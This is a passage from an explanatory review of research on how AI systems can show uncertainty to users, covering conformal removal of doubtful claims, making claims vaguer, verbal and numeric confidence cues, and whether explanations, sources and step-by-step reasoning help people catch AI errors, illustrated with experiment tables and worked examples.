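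| | Trust (1–5) | Right judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Rated completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3.22 | 78% | 58% | 3.45 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% | 3.39 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% | 3.61 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% | 3.07 |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 56% | 3.43 |

People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred doubtful content than in any of the other three versions. They also made more correct judgements than people who saw doubtful content highlighted, but not significantly more than people who saw the original text. The differences in opening Wikipedia and in completeness could be due to chance.

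The experiment made hiding content look better than it would be in practice. Do and Geyer used human labels to decide which facts were wrong and treated them as perfect, so removal and blurring never touched a true fact and left no false ones behind, and the higher trust was deserved. Participants also knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to miss what was hidden. Real software would hide some true claims and leave some false ones, and the experiment doesn't show how people would fare with the result.

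### Removing claims until the rest meets a target

*Conformal* methods address part of this problem by choosing how much to remove so that the remaining text meets a stated error target. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted them to long text. The procedure needs a set of past outputs in which people have labelled every claim as right or wrong:

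1. Software gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it recurs when the model answers again.
2. For each past output, it records the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim. Removing everything up to that score would have left only right claims.
3. It sorts these recorded scores from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the cut-off for new outputs.
4. It removes every claim at or below the cut-off from a new output and joins the remaining claims into a text.

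With *n* past outputs and an accepted failure rate of *α*, the cut-off is the score in position *k*, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine past reports, and their highest-scoring wrong claims have scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.93. For an 80% target, *k* is 8, so the software removes every claim scoring 0.82 or less.

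This works because, if a new report is like the old ones, its highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when ranked with theirs. In eight of the ten, it falls below the cut-off, so the software removes it and all the other wrong claims. The chance that every remaining claim is right is therefore at least 80%. A 95% target would require position 10, which doesn't exist with nine reports, so the software would have to remove everything. That target needs at least 19 labelled reports.

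The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. But if they separate right claims from wrong ones poorly, the cut-off has to be high, which removes many right claims too. When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4, the share with no errors rose from less than a third to about 80%, but around half the claims were removed. On maths problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points with only about a tenth of the claims removed.

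Removing a claim can also break an argument that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An empty answer counts as a success because it makes no claims and so contains no errors. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this matters. The study applied conformal removal, with a target of 95%, to answers from GPT-6 Luna, which had searched Wikipedia for evidence.

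| Set of questions | Answers with any claims left | Claims left | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, but most of those were blank. Of the non-blank answers, the only ones an operator can use, 89% were fully supported. That is better than the 65% without filtering, but below the 95% an operator might expect.

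A better scoring method would probably preserve more claims. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages, which is a rough guide to whether a passage supports a claim. They also set each cut-off with only 30 labelled answers, so the cut-off for the 95% target was the highest score recorded among them. But losses were also heavy in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B and kept between 4% and 31% of claims at a 95% target.

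The guarantee is also an average over outputs like those used to set the cut-off. It doesn't mean any particular report has a 95% chance of being right, and it can fail when the material changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set cut-offs with claims from GPT-4 and applied them to outputs from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially in maths. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough such claims when setting the cut-off brought the share back to the target, but left many more outputs empty. An organisation that switches models or starts handling a new kind of case would therefore need to label new examples.

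### Making a claim less specific

A model that can't reliably give the exact day someone was born may still give the correct year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a system that prompts the model for its confidence in each claim. For each doubtful claim, the system requests a series of vaguer versions, such as "born in July 1897", "born in 1897" and "born in the late 19th century". It keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a threshold and drops the claim if none does.

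To compare making a claim vaguer with removing it, they measured how much information the vaguer claim keeps. They scored each description by how few people it fits in the database Wikidata. "Born in London" fits about 20,000 of 12 million people and scores 0.39, while "born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information by this measure.

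They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, at many thresholds. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of removing them reduced the error rate, averaged over different amounts of retained information, by a relative 21% on biographies and 13% on other topics. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the reduction was 36%. The system leaves claims unchanged when the model is confident about them, so it can't fix errors in those claims. A vaguer claim may also be no use to the operator, for instance if a form asks for a city of birth.

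### What the operator loses when software hides a doubt

Deleting a doubtful claim saves the time needed to check it, but the operator loses the claim if it is true. In the example with five errors among 100 claims, deleting every marked claim would remove four errors and nine or ten true claims. The table compares the average time lost per marked claim under each treatment, again assuming that an uncorrected error wastes 60 minutes and that a two-minute check fixes 90% of errors.

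| Treatment | Average cost per marked claim |
|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 18 min |
| Mark it, and the operator checks it | 4 min |
| Remove it | 0.7 × the cost of losing a true claim |

Removing a doubtful claim is the best option if missing a true one would be less harmful to the operator than losing about five minutes. That may be the case for a minor detail in a biography, but not for "allergic to penicillin" in a medical summary, which a doctor would want to see even if it were probably false. If the operator cannot check the claim, marking it as doubtful loses much of its advantage, and making it vaguer may be the best option.

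A doctor could also settle the doubt about penicillin by asking the patient, but only if the summary mentions it. Blurring the detail to "allergic to some medicines" is less drastic than omitting it, but gives the doctor much less to ask about.

Removing low-confidence content leaves the errors with high confidence scores, which operators are also least likely to suspect. If people trust filtered text more, as they did in Do and Geyer's experiment, they may check for these errors even less.

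Showing that something is missing would avoid some of these losses. Most of the six people Do and Geyer asked preferred marking removed text with a short "[..]" over a longer notice or no sign at all. Do and Geyer also suggest letting readers hover over the gap to see the hidden text, though they did not test this. Goren and colleagues similarly recommend telling readers in high-stakes settings when a system has made a claim less specific.

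## Expressing confidence in words, labels or numbers

An interface can express the same doubt in words ("I'm not sure, but..."), with a label ("low confidence") or as a number ("30%"). Earlier research reviewed by Kim and colleagues suggests that people find words more natural than numbers, although words are less precise. However, even experts often misread numbers.

Developers who want a system to express confidence in words need to know how readers interpret those words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people rate how much confidence many hedging phrases convey, and built a small tool that turns a hedge into a confidence score. But these ratings do not show what operators do after reading a hedge.

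### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to hedged answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

One group saw plain answers, and another had no AI. In the other two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The AI answered four of the eight questions correctly. The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

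| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no doubt. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results do not establish that first-person wording works better. The groups did differ in willingness to depend on the AI, which only first-person doubt reduced. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers".

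An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Group that saw no doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
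| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Within each group, hedges helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. First-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that first-person doubt raises overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43%. Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so even randomly placed hedges helped. If an AI were right 95% of the time, randomly placed hedges would lower accuracy, and only hedges concentrated on its errors could help.

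The first-person group also did better on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges). The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models, but seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of all of them. There is no sign here that hedging some answers made people more likely to accept wrong answers without a hedge.

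Participants also explained the AI's uncertainty differently depending on the wording. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A few participants in the two groups thought the AI was trying to avoid liability or to seem more human, and someone who reads a hedge as a legal formality has little reason to check the answer.

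### What people infer from tone and length

People form an impression of how reliable an answer is even when it contains no explicit doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared that impression with the model's internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

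When given ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also much worse than the models' own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
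| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants used to easier questions would expect better. The study also used old models. The gap in AUROC is harder to attribute to these factors, because it shows that useful information about individual answers did not reach the reader.

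A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". There were three lengths, with medians of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. An operator may therefore find a long answer more convincing than a short one without being better able to tell whether it is right.

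Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it added, as a reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two confidence cut-offs and kept only the responses that paired low confidence with "not sure", medium with "somewhat sure" and high with "sure". For all three models, people's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations.

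No participant used a system that consistently worked this way, so the result is simulated. People who learned that the wording was informative might follow it more closely, and a confidently worded error might then mislead them more.

Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, people could search the web, and those without AI got 74% of the questions right. This may be why doubt improved accuracy there.

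### What people think "85%" means

People disagree about what a confidence percentage is a percentage of, even though it seems less vague than words. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. All eight thought it would be useful to know how confident the chatbot was. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, though some found the percentages vague because nothing showed how the chatbot had calculated them.

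The participants interpreted the number in several incompatible ways, and some switched between interpretations during the same interview. The table shows what four of these interpretations would mean for an invented answer with 20 statements, labelled "85%".

| How someone reads "85%" | What that person would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that something is wrong |
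| The share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 statements are wrong |
| The share of the answer that comes from its source | Three statements have no support, and the source could also be wrong |
| Proof that the AI has checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

The first two readings require different amounts of checking, and the last requires none. Good calibration cannot resolve this ambiguity, because a score can be calibrated for only one of these meanings at a time. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents and where it comes from. For example, an interface could replace "85% confident" with "of 100 answers with this score, about 85 were entirely correct", if the developer has data to support this.

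Some participants also expected more certainty than any accurate confidence score could offer. One said of a health question, "I would want it to be 100%". The same person said that a wrong answer marked as high confidence would make them "very mad" and probably stop them using AI.

### What people say they want and what they do

A survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly followed the interviews. Most respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially about health (79%), legal matters (77%) and money (72%). For everyday questions, 59% thought so.

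Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided. Almost 95% said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. These figures are self-reported, so people may check less than they say.

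Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of six designs:

- no confidence cue
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
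- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree".

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again. Among those who saw a confidence cue, high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of the answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The difference between wrong and right answers was almost exactly the same (3.62 and 3.77). Participants could evidently tell very little about accuracy from the content, even though one wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day.

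The choice of design mattered even less. Labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, but the difference was small (about 0.13 standard deviations) and may be due more to the numbers shown than to the format. Half of those who saw a percentage saw "30%", which may sound worse than "low confidence", and a design that showed 60% might have given a different result. Lower trust is not a fault in itself, since half of all the answers were wrong.

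Once people knew whether the answer was right, the design no longer had a significant effect on trust or on their overall impression of the chatbot, but correctness had a very large effect. Among people who had seen a confidence cue, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence cues and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Some of that may just be the initial boost wearing off, but Warren and colleagues take the pattern as a reason to err on the side of showing too little confidence.

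The experiment measured first impressions of one static example. Participants did not have to act on the answer, could not check it and did not see enough answers to learn how reliable the cues were. The small effects therefore do not show that confidence cues would have little influence on decisions. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues address that influence more directly, but both tested only words. None of the three studies shows whether operators make better decisions with words or with numbers.

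### Whether a model's hedges match its confidence

A hedge is informative only if a model uses it more often when less certain. *Verbalised confidence*, which includes numbers and hedges, often fails this test. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of methods for estimating uncertainty, describes it as often overconfident.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* proposes *faithful uncertainty* as a goal for developers. A model's language is faithful if it sounds confident when the model would give the same answer again, and doubtful when the model might give a conflicting one. A perfectly calibrated model can still be unfaithful, for example if it adds "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer and 60% of its answers are correct.

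Faithfulness should be easier to achieve than accuracy, because a model's words need to match only its own probabilities, not the facts. A model that has learned a misconception and repeats it every time is faithful when it states the misconception confidently. An operator will probably take "I'm sure" to mean that the answer is correct, when it means only that the model would give the same answer again.

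Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing how decisive a statement sounds with how consistently the model makes it. On the scale in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, for example because every answer sounds certain. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested many models and found they consistently scored poorly. Better instructions in the prompt improved the scores by up to 61%, and human raters usually preferred the resulting answers to those from a simpler request to express uncertainty.

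These scores assume that a model means by "perhaps" what people mean by it. A model could use the word in its own way but consistently, in which case an operator could learn its habits. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge *E*, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it:

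$$MIC(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} conf(s_i)$$

Here *S* is the number of sentences that contain the hedge, and *conf* is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the sentence. If "perhaps" appears in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, its value is 80%. If "almost certainly" has a value of 85%, the operator learns very little from the choice between the two phrases.

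The models' hedges were similarly bunched together. Within a set of questions, the values of a model's different hedges typically varied by only 8% to 29% of their average, even though its confidence in individual sentences ranged from near 0 to near 100%. The hedges also changed meaning between tasks. For GPT-5, a hedge's value differed from the model's actual confidence by an average of 11 percentage points on similar questions, but 26 points on a different set.

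Models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different tasks was 0.86 when unhedged sentences counted as a category and 0.39 when they did not. Larger models used hedges more consistently than smaller ones but distinguished less between them. Prompts of the kind *MetaFaith* recommends made the differences between hedges even smaller.

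Liu and Cohan told the models to answer briefly and use at most one hedge per sentence, so their results may not hold in ordinary conversation. They also did not test long reports. For now, an operator has some reason to treat a hedge as a warning, but little reason to give much weight to the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

### What training does to hedging

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that models need training after pretraining to learn to hedge at all, because pretraining text is mostly written in an authoritative tone. But fixed training examples can teach a model to express unwarranted doubt, such as by answering "I don't know" to a question it can answer. The right hedge depends on how reliably that particular model can answer the question, which changes as training continues.

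Later training can also damage the internal signal that hedges are meant to convey. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after they were trained to follow instructions, using about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times more common. For Mistral 7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but much of it remained when the researchers gave both versions the same plain prompts. Hedges based on these probabilities would give little warning of such errors, though the study did not measure hedges themselves or test leading systems.

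Training can increase hedging without making it more informative. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training a small image-description model on an AI judge's preferences. On one test, the model's use of "seems" and similar phrases rose from 82 times to 315, which the paper attributes to the judge's stylistic preferences. A model can pick up such a habit without hedging more often where it is likely to be wrong than where it is likely to be right.

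*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model state a confidence with each answer and rewards both accuracy and calibration. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the model's wording more faithful to its confidence, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* lists it among the methods that improve this match. A developer can also rewrite the model's hedges afterwards without changing the model, as Yeh and colleagues do, but the new wording can be no more accurate than the confidence estimate it is based on.

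Developers may hesitate to use any of these methods if people prefer decisive answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that doubt in a long text can be attached to one date or one line of code without interrupting the rest. The preference could still shape models through training. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may explain themselves too convincingly because people choose between answers during training and tend to favour long, detailed ones. Those people often don't know which answer is right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, high confidence made an answer look better specifically when people didn't know the right answer.

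## Giving explanations, reasoning and sources

Giving reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing, as a confident tone can. Language models usually give reasons without being asked, so operators often have to judge an answer and its explanation together.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. In their experiments, 1,626 people decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's explanations highlighted words in the review that favoured its answer, or argued for one of the options in a logic question. People who saw these explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence score. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people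 more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

If an AI wrongly called a review positive and highlighted its opening praise, a reader could stop there and miss the disappointed ending. Bansal and colleagues therefore also tried explaining a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

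Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been easy to see.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person only has to check that it crosses no walls. A valid path proves that there is a way out, though an invalid one does not prove that there is none.

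An explanation that helps with one question may be useless for a slightly different one. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, drawing a path to that exit proves little, because another exit may be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but one sentence is not enough to confirm that a film review is positive overall.

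Under the earlier rule, a check is more worthwhile when it takes less effort, and the path through the maze reduces that effort. A persuasive paragraph may only make an error seem less likely, so the operator checks less even though the answer is no more reliable.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, including two of Bansal's tasks, the pair did better than either alone even without explanations. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so later experiments are a fairer test of this pattern.

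### Reasons, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. A fictional AI answered half of the eight wrongly. Its answers appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

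The last column of the table shows projected results for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

| Shown with the answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Average in the experiment | Projected average, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72% |
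| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit.

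In the projection, explanations look better than sources because they persuade people to accept the AI's answers, which are usually right. But someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, well above any figure in the column.

Fok and Weld object to counting every accepted error as overreliance. Someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether people follow whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. By that standard, a persuasive explanation from a much more accurate AI can be useful, but it does not make the operator better at catching errors.

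Without sources, participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With sources, the ratings were 5.99 and 5.44.

Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the AI's error. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

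This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can spot such a contradiction without looking anything up. However, the contradictions arose naturally on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most people accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction, so people may not check an answer even when checking is easy.

### Bad reasoning with a right answer

An AI's answer can be right even when its reasoning contains a mistake. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, with step-by-step reasoning that was either sound or flawed. In one example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast. In the flawed version of its reasoning, it places Miami in California but then says that the city is on the Atlantic.

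The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. The reasoning appeared immediately, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button.

| | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Confident sentence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Doubtful sentence | 84% |
| Shown at once | 89% |
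| Shown after a delay | 95% |
| Shown on request | 88% |

Flawed reasoning and expressions of doubt both significantly reduced acceptance. The timing made no significant difference, but each version had only 22 or 23 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The confident sentence changed what people accepted about as much as a real flaw in the reasoning did, even though it added no evidence. Several participants said they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and some became wary when the reasoning did not match the answer. Their wariness makes sense if such mismatches often accompany errors, but not in cases like the Miami question.

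The study measured acceptance and trust, not whether people found the faulty step. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) treats finding the error as a separate skill and compares ways of laying out reasoning partly by whether people can do it. This measure would distinguish an operator who spots the mistake about California from one who only senses that something is wrong.

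### When no fact can settle the question

If an explanation helps only by making an answer easier to verify, it should mostly persuade when there is no definite answer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) studied a task without one, asking 124 people to label three news items each as left-wing, centrist or right-wing. Participants then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and could change their minds.

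The researchers compared these labels with the usual political leaning of each item's publisher. GPT-4o's label matched it 49% of the time.

| Share of people's labels that matched the publisher's leaning | Before seeing the AI's label | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI's label matched | 68% | 76% |
| AI's label differed | 26% | 18% |
| All items | 47% | 47% |

People moved towards the AI's label whether or not it matched the publisher's, and the changes cancelled out. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, by almost the same amount in both cases. Those who saw the longer explanation changed 20% of their labels, compared with 8% for those who saw the shorter one. This resembles the earlier finding that longer answers increase people's confidence without helping them judge the answers.

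Everyone saw the label and the explanation together, so the label alone may have changed some minds. Confidence may also have risen because people were reading the item a second time. A label that differs from the publisher's leaning may still be correct, since a right-wing newspaper can publish a neutral article. The study therefore shows that people moved towards the AI's label, but not how many made a mistake by doing so.

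### Medical explanations and the reader's knowledge

Medical cases have right answers, but the reader needs some medical knowledge to check an explanation. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 Chinese medical students chose medicines for patients described in short texts. All saw GPT-4o's recommendations, which were right 73% of the time, and about half also saw its explanations.

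The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was a modest gain:

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

Reasons did more harm when GPT-4o also gave probabilities, such as "70% medicine B, 30% medicine A". In cases where GPT-4o was wrong, adding reasons lowered people's accuracy by 6.6 points when it gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it named a single medicine. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the percentages express. A designer who adds reasons to a confidence score therefore cannot assume that the score will still make people cautious.

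One proposal is to show explanations only when the AI is very confident. In calculations, this policy achieved 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% for always showing explanations. Its benefit depends on how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and operators would still see persuasive explanations for confident errors.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found harm without a matching benefit. They gave 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main clinical training, 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The figures in the table come from Solan's (2026) news report on the trial.

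| | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that were the option the misleading explanation favoured | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Correct explanations did not significantly improve students' accuracy, but students who saw them were more confident even when they answered wrongly. Students who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

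Students seem to have followed misleading explanations more readily than correct ones, so they probably did not simply believe whatever they read. Those given misleading explanations chose the favoured wrong option on about 64% of questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If students had followed correct explanations as readily, they should have got far more than 23% right. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to an answer or been harder to follow. A score of 21% is also about what guessing would give on questions with five options, so these students had little knowledge to test an argument against.

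According to the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's control group had no AI help. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of a wrong suggestion from the effect of the reasons given for it. Its misleading explanations were also entirely wrong by design, while a real explanation may be wrong in only one step.

AI explanations seem less likely to mislead more experienced readers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study, led by Orson Xu, of nearly 800 people who diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Explanations written by a language model raised the accuracy of people without medical training by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

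That contrast may come partly from the tasks. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the untrained participants judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors had the harder job of listing possible diagnoses. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the doctors, and they deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. This supports Fok and Weld's view that people can verify an explanation only if they know enough about the subject. Even so, the doctors did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

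Both doctors and untrained people were more likely to defer to the AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. This is more direct evidence for having operators answer first than the experiments on single answers gave, at least when operators know enough to form a useful first opinion.

### An experiment that seems to favour step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI assistance. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

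| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

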